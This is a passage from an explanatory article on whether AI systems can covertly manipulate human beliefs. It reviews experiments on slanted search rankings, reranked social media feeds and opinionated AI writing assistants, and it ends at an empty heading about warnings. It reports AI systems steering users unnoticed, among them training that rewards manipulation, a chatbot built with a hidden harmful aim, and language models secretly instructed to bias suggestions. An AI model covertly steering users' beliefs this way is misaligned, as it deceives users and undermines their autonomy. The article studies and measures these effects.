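# Whether AI Systems Can Manipulate Human Beliefs Without Their Users Noticing

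## What it means to be manipulated without noticing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence a growing share of what people read, buy and believe. Search engines and social media feeds rank what people see, writing tools suggest phrases, shopping assistants recommend products, and chatbots answer questions about health, money and politics. Most of this influence is harmless, and much of it is useful. The concern is influence that changes what someone thinks or chooses without offering reasons the person could weigh and without the person noticing.

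How common this kind of manipulation is remains unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes several experiments in which AI-generated text changed people's beliefs at least as effectively as non-expert humans did. It found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there than manipulation by humans. It also notes that researchers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation, so the same experimental result may be manipulation under one definition and ordinary salesmanship under another.

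### Informing, persuading, nudging, deceiving, manipulating

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her choose a broadband contract. If the chatbot lists the price and length of every available contract, it informs her. If it says that a cheaper two-year contract would probably suit her because she has stayed with one provider for six years, it persuades her by giving a reason she can check and reject. If it puts the two-year contract at the top of the list and leaves the others one click away, it nudges her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, used it for any way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the provider will stop selling monthly contracts on Friday, it deceives her.

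Now suppose her earlier messages show that she works from home and dreads losing her connection. The chatbot repeatedly mentions real outages among monthly customers but leaves out that two-year customers lose service just as often. It manipulates her, although nothing it wrote was false. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons to weigh. The chatbot's technique is selective framing, which means presenting true information with wording, emphasis or omissions that make one option look better.

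The categories overlap. Manipulators often lie, and even a nudge that looks innocent, such as the order of a list, becomes manipulation if a provider paid for the top spot while the customer assumes the order reflects her needs.

### Hidden influence and the nagging teenager

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation differs from other kinds of influence because it is hidden. They compare it with coercion, which leaves the victim's judgement intact. A robber with a gun removes every acceptable option but one, yet the victim understands what is happening and why handing over the wallet makes sense. Persuasion also leaves judgement intact. Manipulation interferes with it, because people cannot allow for an influence they do not know about. Once they learn that someone wants them to do something, they can take that into account and discount it, resent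 it or go along with it.

Susser and colleagues test the idea on a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, his friends parade fine martinis in front of him and he gives in. This is not manipulation on their account, since he could see what his friends were doing and fought the temptation himself. In the other version, his friends know he worries about his weight, so before a night out they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will probably see them. He reads them, suspects no plan and stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though he agrees that he should not have been drinking. On this account, an influence can be manipulative even when the information is true and the outcome is good, so checking a chatbot's answers for accuracy is not enough to rule out manipulation.

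Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is hard to define, asking whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that usually hold, and that an influence is hidden when it violates them. Smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if the public learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them so that people would switch from smoking to drinking, it would rightly feel manipulated. The test also works well for software. Few users know a search engine's ranking formula, and they don't need to. But they do assume that it ranks results by usefulness to them, and an unlabelled paid placement violates that assumption.

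Plenty of manipulation happens in plain view, which is a problem for defining it as hidden influence. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as counterexamples. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows who is pushing, how and for what. Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and persuasion by a bad reason if the target can resist but does not. This reply is consistent, but it keeps the definition by reclassifying something that most speakers already call manipulation.

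Other philosophers hold that the manipulator hides an intention rather than the influence itself, so a manipulator is someone whose real aims differ from the ones they present. This definition covers Iago and a shopping assistant that poses as neutral, but not the teenager, who nags openly and whose aim is just as obvious, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation takes two forms, deception and playing on a person's weakness, and several philosophers have followed him.

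It seems best to distinguish manipulation from secrecy. Influence is covert when its existence, purpose or direction is not apparent to the person influenced. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off exploits the user's loneliness openly. The calorie articles were covert, but they may not have exploited any weakness, since they gave the man facts he could weigh.

### When the manipulator is software

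In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues sort notions of AI manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would raise the score its training rewards. A video recommender scored by watch time, for example, does better if viewers acquire a taste for videos that keep them watching. The change is intentional if it is the point of the system's behaviour rather than a by-product, covert if the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if the person ends up worse off. Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing such an incentive intentionally and covertly. This definition doesn't require harm, so a system could manipulate someone into eating better.

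The definition says "as if" because intent is hard to apply to software. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation requires intent, because people expect accidents and unseen causes in life but not secret meddling. One can ask a human suspect what they wanted or look for a written plan, but a trained model contains no such document. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers to raise a score, and a tactic that presses on users' loneliness can emerge because it raises that score, even if no engineer thought of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that common training methods that reward a model for answers people approve of may also reward it for manipulating them.

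*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots under European Union law, says that a system can have an intention because its designer has one. This is harder to apply when a deep-learning system, which has learned its behaviour from data, acts independently of the people who built it. The paper also offers a substitute from negligence law, which is to ask whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Another substitute is to watch the system's behaviour. If it drops a tactic that stops influencing people and switches to one that does, influencing them seems to be its purpose. If it keeps using the tactic anyway, the influence seems more like a side effect. Neither substitute is quite what people mean when they say that a person intended something.

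### What exactly the person fails to notice

"Without noticing" is also ambiguous. People may not notice that a source is steering them, like the man reading about calories. They may notice the steering but be wrong about whose interest it serves, like the smokers in the story about the alcohol industry. Or they may not notice that their own view has changed.

A person can know that a chatbot is trying to influence him and still not notice that his opinion has changed. For example, a man might rate a hybrid car at 5 out of 10 before he talks to a car dealer's chatbot. The website says plainly that the dealer runs the chatbot and wants to sell hybrids, so he discounts the sales talk, or thinks he does. Afterwards he rates the car at 7 and tells a friend that he has always rather liked it, unaware that his opinion has changed. He already knew who was trying to persuade him and why, so a label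 on the chatbot would have given him no new information.

People can sense that they are being steered without knowing how. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that pursued a hidden harmful aim while giving advice, and an interface that labelled its tactics. One person in an early trial had sensed that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", until the labels gave them a name for it.

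People may also keep a changed view after they stop using the AI that produced it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people sorted images of invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The task was easy to do alone and the AI's errors were noticeable, but participants copied them and kept making the same kind of error after the AI was gone. Their behavior alone doesn't establish whether they knew they had picked up a habit, but Vicente and Matute cite evidence that people can learn from machines without being fully aware of it.

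### Survival, mortality and the pre-ticked box

Psychologists had studied this sort of influence for decades before chatbots. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients lived, and others read how many died. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reprinted the two versions and the overall result.

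| Per 100 patients | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 the first year, 34 five years | 10 die in the operation or recovery, 32 within a year, 66 within five |
| Radiation | 100 survive treatment, 77 the first year, 22 five years | 0 die in treatment, 23 within a year, 78 within five |
| Respondents choosing radiation | 18% | 44% |

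The two columns contain the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman explain the gap by arguing that cutting the chance of early death from 10% to nothing feels like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. Each respondent read only one wording and had a preference that felt like their own, so none of them could have detected the effect by introspection. It shows up only when the groups are compared.

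A surgeon who quotes an operation's survival rate rather than its death rate may be manipulating the patient, even though some choice of wording is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Bumping into people there is unavoidable, but that does not excuse a job applicant who uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a chatbot has to phrase its answer somehow and put something first, but it can still manipulate the user through how it does so.

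The other classic case is the default, the option that takes effect, or is already filled in, unless the person changes it. In a 2003 online experiment, 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate (opt-in), 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Of those who had to choose with no default, 79% agreed to donate, so the opt-in form led people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so laziness is a poor explanation. People may instead take a default as a recommendation, or feel a departure from it as a loss. Prescribing software also sets defaults when it fills in doses and quantities for the doctor.

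The effect of defaults looks even larger in national figures on consent to organ donation. In four European countries where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% counted as consenting; where they had to opt out, between 86% and nearly 100% did. The effect on donation itself was modest, because families object and hospitals differ. After adjustment for such differences between countries, an opt-out default was associated with about 16% more donors, 16.4 per million people against 14.1. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review in *Behavioral Science & Policy*, likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

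### How large, and how sure

Researchers disagree about whether nudges work in general, and they measure the effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far individual answers typically fall from the average. Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 7, and those who used a neutral chatbot average 4.0 while those who used a slanted one average 4.3. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the slanted group rates the policy higher than about 58% of the neutral group. Had people agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the same 0.3-point difference would have been half a standard deviation.

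In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That would put the average nudged person above roughly two thirds of people who weren't nudged. The team also saw signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data the same year with a method that corrects for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

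Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, and some nudges may work well even if many do nothing and the average effect is near zero. Defaults are the most likely to work, since interventions of that type had the largest effects in the original pooled analysis. Even so, a large effect from one small published experiment is probably an overestimate, in chatbot research as in cafeteria research.

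### Measuring what people do not report

Susser and colleagues point out that "manipulate" is a success word, like "deceive", so a slanted message that changes nobody's mind is only an attempt. To show that manipulation succeeded, researchers have to show that people changed. They usually start by randomly assigning people to a steering version of a system or a comparison version, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in what the system did. They record attitudes before and after. Smith and colleagues, for instance, had people rate their belief in a set of statements, discuss one of the topics with the chatbot, and rate their belief again. The first rating records each person's starting point. The comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, since just thinking about a topic for ten minutes can change an opinion.

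Questions about whether the system seemed balanced, favoured one side or affected people's opinions come last, because they would put people on guard if asked earlier.

Many studies report the shift in percentage points of agreement or belief. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved 17 points after talking with an AI system and 9 points after talking with other people. Converting such figures into standard deviations requires knowing how much the responses varied.

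Participants' answers about whether they noticed the steering give a detection rate, the share who did. This rate means little unless researchers ask the comparison group the same question. If 30% of people with a slanted assistant call it biased, and 20% of people with a neutral one do too, the slant accounts for only about ten percentage points. The rate also depends on the system. The first chatbot that Smith and colleagues built was so blunt that people in the early trial often saw through it unaided, and the team made it subtler before the main experiment.

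People who don't report being manipulated may still have noticed it, and Carroll and colleagues caution against relying on people's own accounts of their awareness. Someone may have felt uneasy halfway through a conversation and forgotten by the end, or noticed the slant and thought it too obvious or too rude to mention. A participant who felt a push without knowing how it worked could have answered either yes or no when asked about it. A pointed question can also lead people to "remember" a suspicion they never had.

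Even with better questions, a randomized experiment can measure how far a group's average opinion shifted but not whose opinions shifted. Suppose 100 people use a slanted chatbot, their average opinion shifts, and 70 of them report nothing odd. The 30 who noticed might account for most of the shift or none of it. Comparing the 70 with the group that used a neutral chatbot is less informative than it seems, because the 70 are no longer a random selection. Many may have found the chatbot balanced because they already agreed with it. The evidence is more convincing if the two full groups, as randomly assigned, describe their chatbots as equally fair and still end up with different opinions.

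## The order of search results and social media posts

A ranking can slant what people believe even if every item in it is genuine. Suppose a search for two candidates finds 30 genuine articles, 15 favouring each, spread evenly over five pages. The search engine could put all the articles favouring one candidate first, without writing or removing any. A voter who reads only the first page would then see six articles favouring that candidate and none favouring the other.

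Most people don't look past the first page of search results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first page drew 91.5% of the clicks, and the first result drew about a third. The last result on the first page got 2.4 times as many clicks as the first result on the second, so a website that dropped one place, from the first page to the second, could lose more than half its visitors.

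People also treat position as a sign of quality, so a high place works as a recommendation even when someone has paid for it. Order has a similar effect in social media feeds. If an algorithm pushes a post below the point where a user stops scrolling, the user doesn't see it and has no way to notice its absence.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson tested the effect of search result order on 4,556 undecided voters in five experiments. In the first, 102 people from the San Diego area read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results. Everyone could open the same pages, but the order favoured Gillard for a third of the participants, Abbott for another third, and neither for the rest. Afterwards,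 they said again whom they would vote for.

The number of people choosing the candidate whom their ranking favoured rose by 48%. In a larger online version with 2,100 Americans, the number rose by 37%. Of those participants, 1,400 saw a slanted ranking. Before searching, 701 of the 1,400 preferred the candidate it favoured, and afterwards 961 did. The extra 260 people are 37% of 701, but only 19% of everyone who saw a slanted ranking.

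Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the search results had "bothered" them, and counted them as aware if they said yes and then described some kind of bias. In the first experiment, a quarter of those shown slanted rankings were aware by this measure. The researchers then disguised the slant by moving one article favoring the other candidate into third place. With this change, no participants in San Diego showed awareness, and only 8.6% did online. The question missed anyone who saw the slant but didn't mind it, so more people may have noticed than these figures show.

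The experiment closest to real life took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well. Support for the candidate favoured by the search rankings rose by 10.6%, less than in the earlier experiments, and 99.5% of participants showed no awareness of the manipulation. *Watching the watchers*, a critique from AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decisions, argues that even this figure exaggerates the effect, because it adds up the effects for all the candidates instead of averaging them. It puts the effect for each candidate at 2–4%. A rough calculation gives a similar result, since if about a third of voters started out favouring each candidate, a 10.6% rise is about 3.5 percentage points. AlgorithmWatch grants that an effect of this size could still matter in close elections, like many in the United States.

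There are other reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Kadoodle's users had agreed to research an election, often one they knew nothing about, using a single source with an extreme slant. The online participants searched for about five minutes and voted immediately afterwards. Real voters also have months of news, advertising and arguments with relatives, which dilute the influence of search results. The experiments also don't show that any real search engine favours a candidate in this way.

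Later research has repeated the basic result. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication by Epstein's group, lists more than a dozen earlier studies that fully or partly reproduced it. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, also from his group, found a rise of 51.5% when the order of YouTube videos favoured one candidate, though it again used an Australian election. The effect seems reliable in this kind of experiment, but repeating the experiment can't tell us how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign.

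### Alerts, and the people who noticed

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether a warning reduces the influence of biased search rankings. Just before Britain's 2015 election, they gave 3,600 people search results about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third saw no alert, a third saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and the rest saw the banner plus a label on each result showing which candidate that result favoured.

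| | No alert | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Participants who showed awareness of bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Rise among those who showed awareness | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Rise among those who did not | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The first column shows a surprising result: among people who saw no alert, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson had seen the same pattern in 2015 and suggested that people trust search rankings so much that a slant seems to confirm that the favoured candidate is better. Someone who finds many glowing articles about Miliband may conclude that the coverage is lopsided because he deserves it. A banner that attributes the slant to the ranking makes this harder to believe, which might be why the gap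 reversed in the group that saw only the banner and nearly vanished in the group that also saw labels. But fewer than a hundred people noticed the bias without help, and they weren't randomly selected, so the comparison can't establish that noticing made them more vulnerable.

The labels reduced the shift further without making many more people mention bias. They seem to have worked by changing what people read. Participants could see that the articles for the other candidate began at the 16th result, and they clicked on those articles more. Few people in the alert groups mentioned bias, even though a banner had told them their results were biased, which shows how much awareness the question failed to measure.

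Even the detailed alert left some of the effect in place. Only rankings that alternated between the two candidates removed it.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments on real feeds avoid many of the problems with the Kadoodle experiments, because people see posts in their daily lives on a platform they already use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarization is hostility towards the other party and its supporters.

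The participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. The extension treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four of these. It changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra hostile posts to other people's feeds, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

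The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, which makes the effects sound larger than the point differences do. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible values from almost nothing to more than 4 points. The experiment didn't test whether the changes lasted.

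Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking", and the participants' answers support her. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports what participants wrote when asked whether the extension had affected their experience. Among people shown fewer hostile posts, 73% said they had noticed no impact, compared with 76% of their control group. Among people shown more, the figures were 73% and 74%. A statistical model used to predict from the written answers whose feed the extension had altered was about as accurate as chance.

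This is much better evidence of unnoticed influence than the question about being "bothered". Randomly assigned groups described their experience almost identically but ended up with different opinions. Participants had also installed the extension knowingly, so they had more reason than ordinary users to suspect something might change.

### Turning X's own algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X itself used in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

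The algorithm changed the views of people who had previously used the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, their answers were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, which would make the average switcher more conservative than about 55% of the people who hadn't switched. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

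Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. Posts from those accounts still appeared after users switched to the chronological feed.

The algorithm also showed fewer posts from news organizations, which supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones. Users would have had to compare the two feeds to see this. Participants knew which feed they were using, so the ranking itself wasn't hidden, but its political lean was much less obvious. The main outcomes covered engagement, opinions and well-being, so they don't show how many people noticed the lean. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X intended it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many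 likes on average, and a ranking that favours popular posts could lean one way as a by-product.

The result calls for some caution because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who deliberately choose it may respond differently from others. The change also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

### Why Facebook and Instagram looked different

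Large experiments during the 2020 US election had suggested otherwise. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, altered people's feeds for three months. In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The team concluded that its findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason, 2023).

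In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of the feed that came from friends, pages and groups with the user's politics from 54% to 36% (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Users did not know whether they were in the treatment or control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which reduced the amount of political news in them by more than half. According to the science news service Scimex, this lowered people's knowledge of the news without significantly affecting polarization.

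The results may differ partly because the Meta studies removed or reduced parts of the feed that participants had already been exposed to. Any effect on their opinions or on the accounts they followed could have happened before the experiments began. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched X's algorithm off, and would have missed its influence if they had tested only that. Nyhan and colleagues, who reduced like-minded content for ethical reasons, similarly suggested that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

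This can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues also changed opinions by reducing how many hostile posts people saw. But they targeted a narrower kind of content, and their participants, who used X, saw far more politics. About 32% of the posts those participants viewed before the intervention concerned politics or social issues, while political content made up about 7% of the typical Facebook user's feed in 2020. A chronological feed also changes several kinds of content at once. On Facebook, it increased political content but reduced uncivil language, and those effects might have partly cancelled out.

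The studies also asked about different opinions. Party loyalty is hard to shift in a few weeks, and neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found much change in partisan hostility. Views on a current criminal investigation or a foreign leader are probably easier to shift. The effects that did appear were small, so an experiment could easily miss them by asking about the wrong opinions.

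The comparison feed in the Meta study was unusual too. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. Guess and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was temporarily showing people less news from untrustworthy sources than usual. This undermines their finding about misinformation more than their finding about attitudes, and it matters less for Nyhan and colleagues, whose two groups both used the altered algorithm. The same problem could affect any experiment on a live platform, including those on X, because companies can change their rankings midway without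 telling the researchers.

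## A writing assistant that favours one side

Unlike rankings and feeds, which influence what people read, a writing assistant influences what they write. Its most common form is autocomplete, which shows a grey phrase after the cursor when the writer pauses and adds it to the text if the writer presses tab. Writers who dislike the phrase can keep typing, so the exchange doesn't resemble an argument with someone who wants to change their mind. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) quotes Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech who helped run the main experiments, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

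### Is social media good for society?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, about a second and a half after they stopped typing. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for half of these writers, why it is bad. In early trials, the model's suggestions had tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers also had the instruction repeated just before each writer's latest sentence.

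People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted people's opinions, the favourable one by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

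The fastest writers produced the most slanted posts, possibly because participants were paid and accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also leaned towards their assistant's side. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Few people noticed the slant. Among writers whose assistant agreed with them, 10% denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", as did 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. The experiment had no neutral assistant to compare these figures with. According to Waldron, the team repeated the experiment with another topic and again found that the assistants swayed people.

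### Standardized tests, fracking and the death penalty

Most of the same researchers later tested the effect on other issues. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) studied 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. Preregistering meant recording their plans before collecting the data, which left them less freedom to pick flattering results.

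In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another wrote with suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of AI-written arguments for testing and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

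On a five-point scale, people who used the slanted autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The average would shift by about that much if half of them moved one step along the scale, for instance from "not sure" towards "yes". If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the effect would be a little under 0.4 standard deviations, nearly twice the size of the 2023 effect.

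The second experiment involved 1,097 people and a newer model, GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) or fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's answers before and after the writing task. The delay also made it harder for participants to remember their first answer and stick to it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes one case in which a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested finishing the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

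The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and GMOs and conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, which carries Cornell's press release and the published abstract. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote unaided did not. A general drift to the left or right would not produce this pattern.

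Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who wrote with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan adds that most denied it had influenced their thinking or arguments. The wording of the first question probably inflates the number who missed the slant, because someone who noticed it but found the arguments sensible might still have agreed. Some of those who denied being influenced may have been right, but if most were, the rest would have had to change their views a lot to produce an average shift of almost half a point.

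### The same case as a list

People who read the list of arguments for standardized testing before writing shifted their views less than people who received suggestions as they wrote. If the assistant had worked only by supplying good arguments, which readers can weigh, the list should have shifted views about as much. The extra effect of autocomplete came from the way the arguments reached people, which bears on whether the influence counts as manipulation.

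It is less clear which part of that process mattered. The list came all at once, before people had begun to write, and they may have skimmed it. The suggestions came one at a time, fitted the sentence in progress and appeared where the writer was looking. Any of these differences could have made the suggestions more effective, even if the act of writing had no effect. In the abstract of their preprint, the researchers attributed part of the influence to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. The experiment better supports their more cautious conclusion in the published abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces, that making the biased information easier to bring to mind doesn't fully explain the influence.

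About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they are not a random sample. But people who refuse arguments for testing are probably more sceptical of testing to begin with, which would make the group look less persuaded than a random sample would.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how suggestions can influence people who reject them. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, then watched a replay of the session and described what they had been thinking at each point. Many had stopped working out what they thought and had started considering whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions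 because "they weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions but, by arguing against them, still wrote about the topics they raised. A third denied any influence because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. When people saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high as when they saw none. In the text they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

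Some of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since a person who starts a sentence about loneliness will see autocomplete suggestions about loneliness. But participants were assigned an assistant at random, so the assistants must have caused the difference in what the two groups wrote about. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch with people around the world.

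This also helps explain why the slant is hard to notice. Writers judge each suggestion by whether they agree with it, and they may judge it quite well. But they don't see the equally sensible suggestions a neutral assistant would have offered, just as a voter who reads one page of slanted search results doesn't see the articles on page four.

### Believing what one has written

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected the shift because older research in psychology had found that people who write in favour of a position often move towards it. Psychologists have several explanations for why this might happen if, for example, a woman who is unsure about fracking writes an essay that mostly supports it with the assistant's help. She may feel uncomfortable that her essay and her opinion differ and change her opinion to match, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. She may have no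 settled opinion and infer from the essay that she must be in favour. This is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. Or writing the essay may have made her think about arguments for fracking, so that she remembers these first when she answers the survey. Psychologists call this biased scanning. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

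All of them could also apply to someone who typed every word herself, if the suggestions influenced what she wrote about. Bhat and colleagues add that people tend to be more persuaded by arguments they produce or develop themselves, especially when they feel free to choose what to write. Their interviewees felt fully in control because they could delete anything they disliked, and that feeling may have made the suggestions more persuasive.

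The assistant may also have changed people's views by telling them something new, which wouldn't depend on them persuading themselves. New information probably explains part of the shift, but the weaker effect of the list suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Jakesch and colleagues found another sign of this in their 2023 data. Posts written with the assistant differed from those of people writing alone by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. If new arguments had gradually won people over, the posts should have moved further towards the assistant's side as they went on.

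The suggestions may also have given people a sense of what others, or at least well-informed people, think. When the assistant contradicted their opinion, only 15% of participants in 2023 denied that it was knowledgeable. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the suggestions sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and eventually began accepting them without reading to the end. Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant, but people can defer to an apparent expert without feeling obliged to. The list in the 2026 experiment also contained AI-written arguments, so deference to their source could explain the whole difference only if it were stronger during writing, which the data don't rule out.

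It is less likely that participants were trying to please the experimenters. They would have had to guess what the experimenters wanted, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about. Guessing was even harder in the 2026 experiments, because the first included unrelated survey questions and the second measured opinions weeks apart.

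### Why the warnings may have failed

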